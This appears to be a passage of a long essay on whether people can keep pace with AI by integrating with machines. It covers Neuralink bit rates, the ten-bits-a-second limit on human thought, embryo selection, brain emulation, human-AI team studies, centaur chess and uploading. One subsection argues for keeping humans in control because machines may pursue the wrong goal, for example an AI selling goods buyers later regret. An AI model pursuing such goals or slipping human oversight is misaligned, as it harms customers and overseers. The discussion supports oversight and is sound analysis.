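Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers, so someone who picks one square a second without mistakes scores about 10. Arbaugh had reached 9.51 by July 2024, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Another participant reached 11.32 in October 2026. The company says this beats most able-bodied people, who average 8 to 10 with a mouse.

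These are the company's own figures, and laboratories use different tasks, so an interface is best compared with a mouse in the same experiment. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people scored only about 5 to 6 bits a second with an ordinary mouse, and between 0.3 and 0.5 with the Brainfingers interface, less than a tenth as much.

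Some people with Neuralink brain implants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another system, tested on two people, that reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode attempted speech from a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, and got about 97 per cent of his words right. These results are wonderful for people who can't move or speak, but a good typist manages 120 words a minute.

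Other companies make different trade-offs. Synchron threads a device with 16 electrodes into a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull but picks up a much coarser signal. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Paradromics reports in *Think Fast* that its implant achieved over 200 bits a second on a benchmark the company designed. This figure measures the device, and no patient has communicated anywhere near that fast.

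Altman has also put money into the idea in his essay. He co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It hopes to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. If this worked, it would remove the best reason healthy people have to refuse an interface, but the company had only a research plan and no product when it launched.

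Neuralink's active trials are for paralysis and loss of speech, and one for blindness is due to follow. None of its listed trials involves healthy people who want to be more intelligent. Contrary Research reports that the company plans to explore voluntary enhancement once the technology has matured and proved safe.

The closest thing to evidence that implants can enhance people comes from devices that send signals into the brain. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory centres of eight epilepsy patients, using patterns based on each patient's own brain activity. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. But they already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and epilepsy often damages memory. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at a job.

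### Ten bits a second

Musk blamed slow fingers for the ten bits a second. Two Caltech biologists, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think the brain itself is that slow. An advanced typist produces two words a second, and a word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

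They find similar rates in tasks that aren't limited by finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One champion studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 11.8 bits a second. Players of the video game StarCraft also reach about 10 bits a second, and people memorising binary digits reach 5.

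Some of their figures are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, so "about 10" covers a range from about 5 to 50. That range is small compared with the billion bits a second they estimate the senses gather, nearly all of which the brain discards.

By the same conversion, typing through an implant at 22 words a minute carries only 1.8 bits a second, and 40 words a minute carries 3.3. Neuralink's cursor record looks more impressive partly because it is scored as if every target were equally likely, whereas a reader can guess much of an English sentence in advance.

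If the brain sets the limit, a faster connection won't help much. Someone who supplied 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours would produce about 72 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A trillion-bit-per-second connection would sit idle almost all the time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around this limit.

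Neuralink's record rose by 19 per cent between July 2024 and October 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly three decades to reach 100 bits a second. In 2024, Musk predicted that the company would soon beat existing records by orders of magnitude. We would expect slow progress if the person is the bottleneck, but it isn't proof, because the task of clicking on squares may itself limit the speed.

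In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts most of this, even though he writes for Paradromics, a company that promotes itself on its data rates. He says the findings seem to contradict the idea that people are limited by their inputs and outputs, and suggests that if anything needs replacing, it may be our thinking.

Angle still wants interfaces with high data rates, for two reasons. First, an implant needs many electrodes to work out even a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Second, he thinks patients want more than efficiency. Zheng and Meister had suggested that most paralysed people could control robotic equipment with a few spoken words, such as "Siri: sip beer", but Angle replies that not everyone wants a machine to pour beer into their mouth.

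He makes the point with an imaginary carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right when it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit, so a blind, paralysed player could score well by telling a robot "left" or "right", but would miss all the fun. That lost enjoyment is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't help Musk's argument, since employers pay for results whether or not the worker enjoys producing them.

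According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Those higher rates might let a person control a robot body gracefully, but a machine-run economy would already have robots that could balance without human control.

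A stronger objection is that Zheng and Meister count only what people do in tasks with a right answer, so they can't count thoughts that people never act on. Hyperdimensional's essay describes a hypothetical AI that reads all the associations behind a piece a writer has in mind, including ones she isn't aware of, and turns them into a prompt. This might carry far more than 10 bits a second, because she wouldn't have to choose the words. Nobody has built anything like it, and it would act on thoughts she hadn't decided to share.

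Better AI also makes bandwidth less important. Neuralink has tested a prototype with one participant, who thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which the AI agent Grok carries out on a computer. The agent lets him do more with the few bits he can send. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) presents this as an example of increasing the bandwidth between brains and computers, which is nearly the reverse. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the company has published no figures for the prototype's speed or accuracy.

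A healthy person can give Grok the same order by speaking. As agents get better at working from short instructions, an implant gives her less advantage over a microphone.

### Changing the biology

If thinking is the bottleneck, people could try to improve the brain itself. Advocates of integration often include this, though it doesn't join anyone to a machine, and Altman's essay predicts genetic enhancement alongside AI.

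The most practical method today is embryo selection. During IVF, a clinic tests a few cells from each embryo. Software adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, and the couple choose the embryo with the best score. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average over choosing one at random. The company Heliospect has since claimed a gain of more than six points.

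Even six IQ points is less than half a standard deviation, which is 15 points, and the parents get no benefit. A child born in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that selecting over ten generations of cells in a laboratory, without waiting for any of them to grow up, might add up to 130 points. But that requires much better genetic prediction than exists now and turning stem cells into working human eggs and sperm, which nobody has done safely.

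Brain organoids, small lumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, might eventually help adults. In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere's cortex and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. By stimulating the tissue, they could make trained rats lick for water. The experiment showed that added human neurons can connect to a living brain, but not that they make the animal cleverer.

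Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that people will eventually need organoids to keep up. In his model the brain has a fixed processing capacity, Φ_H. An interface can connect it to a machine of any size, but the person can only follow as much information from the machine as her own brain can handle. So the part of each decision that is really hers stays within a limit set by Φ_H. AI's ability, meanwhile, grows as

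Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0) × e^(kt)

where t is time and k is the growth rate. It overtakes the unaided brain first and the brain with an interface later. Organoids have no such limit in the model, because Kitamura assumes that people can keep adding them and that each one increases the brain's own capacity.

Kitamura's argument against relying on interfaces is better than his argument for organoids. If AI matched one human brain today and doubled every year, it would match 1,024 brains after ten years, and a person would need extra tissue equal to 1,023 brains to keep up. The person would have nowhere to put that much tissue, and organoids already struggle to grow beyond a few millimetres in a dish because they have no blood supply. Kitamura also limits how much information can flow between a brain and a machine but, inconsistently, sets no similar limit between a brain and the added tissue.

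### Brain emulation

Emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer simulation. The usual plan is to preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection. A computer then simulates how the neurons affect one another. With current methods, the scan destroys the brain.

If it worked, emulation would escape the limit of ten bits a second, which implants can't do. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could make decisions at 10,000 bits a second. Its owner could also copy it, and such copying drives the economy in Hanson's *The Age of Em*.

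The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect and building models that behave like the original. Mapping has advanced furthest. Scientists published a nearly complete map of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024, a large collaboration finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain followed in 2025, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons.

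Philip Shiu and colleagues have already used the fly map to build a crude emulation. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire, so the model's behaviour depended on how the neurons were wired together. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active too. Over 90 per cent of the predictions they checked against real flies were right. However, these mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model can't learn or remember anything.

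A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Imaging one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, estimates that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and around $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

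Costs like these can fall quickly, as the price of reading a human genome did. The harder problem may be that a wiring map leaves out much of what neurons do. It doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how hormones change it, or how it changes when the person learns. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for four decades and still can't reproduce everything a worm does. To check an emulation of a person, they would also want recordings of that person's neurons, and no existing method can record more than a tiny fraction of them.

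### Keeping pace with AI

AI tools improve as fast as AI does because they are AI. The other forms of integration depend on surgery, childhood or very difficult biology, which are all slow. When Arbaugh received his implant, most programmers who used AI used it to complete lines of code. By July 2026, agents could do all the engineering on a research project without human help. Over the same period, Neuralink added about thirty participants and improved its cursor record by a couple of bits per second.

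The comparison is a little unfair, because medical companies have to prove their devices are safe. But healthy people would presumably want more proof than paralysed patients, as they have more to lose. The pivotal trial is for people with ALS, and Neuralink hasn't said how long it will take. Even if regulators approved the implant soon afterwards, Neuralink would still have to show that the implant gives a healthy worker something a keyboard doesn't.

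AI might speed up this research. If machines became able to do all productive work, they could presumably design better implants, grow organoids and trace neurons much faster than people can. Emulation could then arrive decades earlier than current progress suggests. But it would arrive only after machines could do all the work themselves, which would be too late to keep people from becoming redundant. People would then depend on the machines, or on whoever owned them, for a way to catch up.

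## Whether an integrated human would still contribute anything

Joining a person to a machine usually makes the person more capable. But an employer who already has the machine will want to know whether adding the person makes the machine more useful by enough to cover what she costs.

### The contribution test

Suppose an engineer earns her firm £200 a day on her own and £1,030 when she works with an AI system (all the figures are invented). The system has made her about five times as productive, but if it would earn £1,000 without her, she adds only £30. If she costs £100 a day, the firm would make more money without her.

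Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, write the two comparisons as

gain to the human = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

where P is performance, H is the human, A is the AI, and H + A is the two together. The engineer's gain is £830 and the synergy is £30. People who advocate merging with machines mostly talk about the first number. Once the machine is the better worker, though, the human part keeps an economic role only if

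P(H + A) − P(A) > cost of the human part

The cost includes the person's food and housing, any implant and its upkeep, and the machine time spent waiting for her or explaining things to her.

This test covers only whether there is any reason to have a person inside the system. Someone who fails it might still find work on her own. In Restrepo's model, people keep some jobs because compute has better uses elsewhere.

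### Waiting for the brain

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less than people expect, because the slow part soon takes up nearly all the time. His law gives

total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of the steps that pass through the person's brain, and s is how many times faster the machine does the rest.

A project that would take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, would take a machine that is 1,000 times faster one hour. If a person has to do 5 per cent of the steps, those take her 50 hours and the rest takes the machine 57 minutes. Together they are about 20 times faster than she would be alone, but the machine would finish about 50 hours sooner without her.

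| Share of steps through the brain | Time for a 1,000-hour project | Speed-up over a human |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 500 hours | 2 |
| 5 per cent | 51 hours | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 11 hours | 91 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 hours | 500 |
| None | 1 hour | 1,000 |

For the combination to run at half the machine's speed, the person can do only about 0.1 per cent of the steps. That share shrinks as machines improve. If the machine were a million times faster than a person, she could spend only about 3.6 seconds on the whole project before halving its speed. If she kept her 5 per cent, the thousandfold improvement in the machine would barely help, because the combination could never be more than 20 times faster than a human.

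A brain implant would help if the connection between brain and machine were the slow part. But if Zheng and Meister are right that the brain itself handles about ten bits a second, most of the delay would remain.

The machine can work on other projects while the person thinks, so only her project is delayed. But her time limits how many projects she can join. In a 2,000-hour working year, she could spend 50 hours on each of 40 projects, while the machine could finish more than 8,000 on its own.

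### When speed matters less

In many projects, most of the time goes to steps that faster thinking wouldn't shorten. A cancer drug trial has to follow patients for years, so a doctor who takes an afternoon to think about the results hardly delays it. If her judgement made the trial even slightly better, she could easily be worth her salary.

But the doctor's judgement has to improve on the machine's, and good doctors can fail to do that. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A doctor checks them all, corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly overrules the AI on 20 scans it had read correctly. Together they get 960 right, so she has helped.

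Now suppose a better AI gets 990 right. If the doctor still catches 60 per cent of its mistakes, she corrects six. If she still overrules about 2 per cent of its correct readings, she introduces about 21 new mistakes, and the total falls to 975. She is as skilled as before, but there are fewer mistakes for her to correct and slightly more correct readings for her to overrule. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". The doctor could avoid the problem by deferring to the AI more often, but then she would also correct fewer of its mistakes.

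Some decisions depend on a particular person's authority rather than on accuracy. For example, chemotherapy requires the patient's consent, even if a machine can predict her choice perfectly. This gives people a permanent place in some decisions, with or without an implant, but it's a poor source of income because nobody pays a patient to consent.

Knowing what other people want is closer to a job than having wants of one's own. A kitchen designer who cooks may notice that a layout will annoy its owner, even if it looks fine on a plan. She contributes as long as she predicts such problems better than a machine does. The machine can also ask the owner, or study thousands of other kitchens and the complaints about them. Once it had overtaken the designer, the owner's wishes would still matter, but as those of a customer.

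### Experiments on human-AI teams

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI against people working alone, but far fewer have also tested the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. It expresses the differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems can be compared.

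On the tasks in these experiments, teams of people and machines did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Another team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues cite as an example, show both results. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task:

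| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 per cent | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the machine's. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no good way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. This weakens the case for integration as a way to stay relevant, since people seem to add most where they already outperform the machine.

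In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Dividing the work might be better, but only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those teams did better by 0.22, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could easily be negative. Teams seemed to do better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options.

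Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text and makes images, and found much the same thing. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better partner by 0.35. The margins of error for that shortfall and the 0.23 found two years earlier overlap, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. Teams that divided the work did better, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

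AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples. The comparison with AI alone rests on 171 of the 1,955 measurements. Still, the update reaches the same conclusion as the earlier analysis from an almost entirely different set of studies. It includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments presumably tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. If human input is harmful because the AI is better than the human, adding a human to current models would reduce performance even more.

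Participants in these experiments often had little practice with the AI they used. Someone who had worked with an AI for years might learn when to overrule it. The experiments also leave out tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone, where a team could be most valuable.

### Medicine, forecasting and software

In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to make difficult treatment decisions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual references, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

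People without medical training can do much worse than the AI they consult. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong with an imaginary patient. Three language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, and did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. Some hadn't told the model enough, and others ignored a correct suggestion.

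In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI scored the risk in each mammogram, then sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 29 per cent more cancers than having two radiologists read every scan, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. But no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial didn't measure how much the radiologists added.

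Forecasting provides the best recent example of people adding something. In 2025, AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, tested an AI forecaster against prices in busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The AI was less accurate than the market, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so each contained information the other lacked. The market prices weren't purely human forecasts, because some traders in these markets are programs. Combining the forecasts didn't require anyone to integrate with a machine.

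In early 2025, the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that they probably no longer slow programmers down, but programmers may still misjudge their effect. If people can be that wrong about how much AI helps them, they could be equally wrong about their own contribution to work done by an AI.

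METR didn't measure an AI working alone. The closest evidence is the test of agents on two unpublished research papers. The agents got stuck on the central questions, so a researcher who could point them in the right direction would presumably still have passed the contribution test in July 2026.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Humans and computers have played chess in teams for nearly three decades, long enough to see what happens as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year played the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008 were open to people, programs and teams combining the two, which became known as centaurs.

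*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently won these tournaments, although programs could already beat the best humans. Two amateurs who were good at running chess software won the first event ahead of grandmasters.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* checks this by comparing 850 freestyle performances with a similar number by computers from the same years. It ranks the performances by how often their moves matched those of Stockfish 4, a stronger program released in 2013. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places, but their average mistake was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams therefore had an advantage on some measures, but a smaller one than their tournament victories suggest.

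In freestyle chess, where humans can team up with computers, the human often contributed something other than chess skill. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* explains that people could stop the computer from spending time on unpromising moves and could compare the advice of different programs. It also reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that this was ceasing to be enough. At a freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third.

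Cowen returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Strong chess programs now work on such different principles that choosing between them in a given position can again be useful, but another program makes that choice rather than a person.

Correspondence chess gave people a better chance, because players have days to think about each move and may use any software. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who had the same programs. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have led to an endgame with an extra pawn but no way to win. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to find it.

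Newer engines closed most of these gaps. The winner of the 5th championship had 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of those wins followed a clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent advanced a single pawn. The next stage of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would have allowed a draw before he completed it.

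The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of games in the 28th final ended in draws. Jouni (2023), in a forum thread titled *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, wrote that the first 55 games to finish in the 33rd were all drawn. Nine wins appeared after one of the players died.

Draws don't prove that the human is useless, because both players have excellent engines and chess is probably a draw if nobody makes a mistake. Even a person with good ideas has almost no room to use them. An economy has more room for improvement than a chess game, but something similar could happen in any job where the machine's work is already close to the best possible.

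Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs to test whether the weaker partner could still contribute. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose which one's move to play. The team's score is the share of points it won against Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
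|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | up to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained only to choose between the two | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

Two mediocre chess players of about equal strength made a much better team, and the best realistic manager was a program that nobody had taught the rules of chess. It had learned which player to trust in which positions. Centaur players said they had this skill, but it apparently doesn't require a human.

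Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. The team kept a small advantage at first, but lost it as the gap widened. The oracle could still improve a very unequal team by a lot, so Maia's suggestions must have included some valuable moves, but no realistic manager could identify them. A person joined to a much better machine might likewise have occasional good ideas that nobody can tell from the bad ones.

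People disagree about how far the lessons of chess apply to other work. In the comments on avturchin's LessWrong post *gwern about centaurs*, one reader objected that we can't easily generalise from games with fixed options and complete information to everything people do. The writer Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made that same generalisation when centaurs (human-computer teams) were winning. That's a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection. In most jobs the goal is less clear than checkmate, which leaves more for a person to do.

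Ciancarini and Pareschi make a more hopeful argument from the same history. They cite research on chess tournaments which found that once engines were strong, ordinary chess ability mattered less and skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more. People can therefore stay valuable by moving to another part of the work, such as setting goals or dealing with exceptions. This worked in chess for a while, until machines became better at that part too. The argument doesn't guarantee that people will always find another part of the work that they do better than machines.

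### Giving up the biological core

Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match machines would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". He described a gradual method in which tiny devices replace neurons one at a time with faster electronic versions. Amdahl's law helps to explain why replacing most of the neurons would probably not be enough. If 5 per cent of the steps in a person's thinking still passed through living neurons, she could think at most 20 times faster, however fast the rest of her brain became. Nearly all the benefit would therefore come from replacing the last few per cent.

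A complete emulation would have no slow part, so it could run as fast as its hardware allowed. But somebody could also copy any software that can do a person's job. Hanson's *The Age of Em* works out how such copying would affect wages.

Suppose an emulated accountant, or "em", can earn £40,000 a year, and the computer and electricity to run her cost £1,000 (both figures are invented). Anybody with the right to copy her can at first make £39,000 a year from each copy. They keep making copies until competition pushes the price of accounting so low that another copy would earn only about the £1,000 it costs to run. If computers then become cheaper, her earnings fall further.

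Malthus expected human wages to fall to subsistence for a similar reason, but it takes about twenty years to raise a human worker and perhaps minutes to copy an em. Even if 99 out of 100 em accountants refused to work for so little, copies of the hundredth could fill all the jobs. Running faster wouldn't help much either, because an em that runs twice as fast does twice the work but needs about twice the hardware.

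Employers would also want to copy only the best workers. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Someone of ordinary ability could pay to have her brain scanned and find that no employer wanted the emulation. She would then have to depend on her savings, although her living costs would be lower.

A law could change this by limiting copies, setting a minimum wage for ems, or giving people control over copies of themselves. The best accountants might then charge high fees. But ems from a country without such a law would work for less, so the protection would depend on keeping those ems out.

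In Hanson's scenario, brain emulations ("ems") earn a living because he assumes they arrive before other kinds of AI can do the same work. If other AI can do it, an em covers its running costs only when the cheapest alternative needs at least as much compute as the em does. Restrepo's lower estimate for a brain is 10^15 operations a second. If an ordinary AI system could do an em's accounting work with 10^13, that work would be worth a hundredth of what it cost to run the em.

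This seems likely for many jobs. A brain devotes much of its capacity to vision, balance, hunger and other things that accountants don't need at work, and an emulation has to simulate most of it. Engineers could remove the unnecessary parts, but the more they removed, the less reason there would be to start from a person. It's also unclear whether the person would survive the changes. Emulations would still limit the price of machine work, since no human job could need more compute than it takes to emulate someone who can do it. So in the long run an emulation could roughly break even in jobs where nobody had found a cheaper design, and would lose money in all the others.

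Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI also looks doubtful now. AI agents are already doing research engineering, while the best brain emulation of an adult animal is a crude model of a fly. Chalmers suggested that people could enhance their emulations, but engineers could apply the same improvements to AI systems that don't emulate a person.

### Keeping a human in the system for control

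People might want a human part in the system even if it produced nothing extra. The usual reason is control, since a person who can follow what a machine is doing and stop it may prevent it from doing something terrible.

Part of this case is about measuring output badly. Suppose an AI system earns £1,000 a day by selling things, but its customers would pay £300 to undo their purchases. A person who redirects it might cut sales to £900 and leave nobody with regrets. The firm's accounts would show that she cost it £100, but by the customers' standards she raised the value of the system's work from £700 to £900. She would pass the contribution test if it measured value to customers and she cost less than £200. This role could last as long as machines sometimes pursued the wrong goal.

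Human control also doesn't have to slow the system much, because choosing a goal takes less time than checking every step. If a person's decisions made up 0.1 per cent of the work, the system would run at half speed. Many people would accept half the growth of a machine-run economy in return for a say in its direction.

A firm or country that kept the person would compete with others that removed the person and worked twice as fast. The fleet operators on GitHub show how quickly human review can shrink when nothing requires it. Human control would therefore probably need a rule that everyone had to follow, and somebody able to enforce it.

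The person would also have to understand enough to make good decisions. There is some evidence that people can learn from machines that are far better than they are. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a superhuman program, chose those that seemed new and teachable, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. All four then did better at finding the program's moves. But four of the world's best players aren't a typical group, and the researchers left out any ideas they couldn't teach. If people couldn't follow most of what a machine did, someone with the power to stop it might make the results worse by overruling it wrongly, as the volunteers judging hotel reviews did.

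Integration could help people control machines if an implant or an emulation let someone follow the machine's reasoning quickly enough to object in time, though no existing implant does anything like this. Musk's comparison of humans to slow-talking trees makes most sense as an argument for this use of integration. Unmodified people can also control machines through courts, elections and off switches, provided the machines are built to obey them.

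Even if integrated overseers were necessary, an economy might need only a few thousand. Their work would keep some humans in charge of the machines, but everyone else would have to rely on being able to choose and dismiss the overseers.

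## Whether the person and human values would survive integration

Putting humans in charge of machines is worth little if the humans must change so much that they stop caring about other people, and integration could change them that much. It could also leave most of humanity behind, or kill the person who integrates, even if something capable and friendly takes her place.

These losses don't have to happen together. If a brain scan killed everyone it copied, but the copies went on loving their children and playing the cello, human values would survive although every individual had died. If a thousand rich people lived on as themselves and everyone else died childless, some individuals would survive but humanity as a group mostly wouldn't. And someone might survive a long series of upgrades but lose human values, such as love of children or music.

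### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Philosophers call moving a mind from a brain to a computer "uploading". In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers argues that a woman would stay fully conscious if tiny devices replaced her neurons one at a time, provided each device responded to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. Her behaviour would never change, so if she said she was conscious at the start, she would go on saying so. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, she could lose all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe.

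This argument works only if devices can copy everything relevant a neuron does, which may be impossible if some of it can't be computed. We must also be able to rule out that consciousness would fade as the devices replace neurons. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can reply that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, as when people with Anton syndrome, who are blind after brain damage, insist that they can see. However, they walk into furniture, and the woman with the devices would not.

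Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, having 1 per cent of his brain replaced with silicon every month for 100 months. If replacing 1 per cent never turns one person into another, the Dave at the end is still the same person. An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees, so the procedure kills Dave slowly. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us slowly too.

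Chalmers is less sure about scanning a brain and destroying it. If the scan left the brain intact, there would be a biological Dave (BioDave) and a digital one (DigiDave), and most people would say that BioDave was the original and had the better claim to Dave's house and friends. It is hard to see why killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that he ran with David Bourget, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and 27 per cent towards survival.

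Nobody knows how to carry out the method Chalmers trusts most, and he would hesitate to undergo the one usually planned for brain emulation.

Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement is also too narrow to cover the enhancements people would need to keep up with machines. It assumes that each device does exactly what the neuron did, so the new brain is no cleverer than the old one, whereas enhancement means fitting parts that behave differently. Chalmers thinks the person could survive that as well, provided the changes are gradual and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. But if every upgrade preserved 95 per cent of someone's remaining original memories, habits and concerns, only about 8 per cent of the originals would be left after 50 upgrades.

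### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their own lives. She mainly criticizes patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain, which could in principle run on other hardware. Kurzweil, who holds a version of this view, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which can last for years while the water constantly changes.

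Schneider's counterexample comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up as the android but finds himself still in the scanner and still ill, while the android gets his legal identity. The man and the android both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having the pattern isn't enough to be him.

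She suggests that a person also has to follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walked out of the scanner followed such a path, but the android didn't. If this is right, a scan can never transfer anyone to a computer, whether or not it destroys the original.

This objection is strong against scanning but weak against gradual replacement. If surgeons replace Dave's neurons in place, he follows an unbroken path and his pattern never changes, so he meets both conditions. To conclude that he dies, Schneider would need a stronger premise, such as that a person is essentially a living brain and body. She describes that view in the extract without adopting it.

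Her argument is stronger for enhancement, which does change the pattern. She told The Next Web (2019) that a few chips wouldn't have a dire impact, but that any cutoff, whether 15 per cent of neurons or 75, seems arbitrary. That makes it hard to know when to stop, but it doesn't show that stopping is unnecessary, because a change can be too large even if there is no exact threshold.

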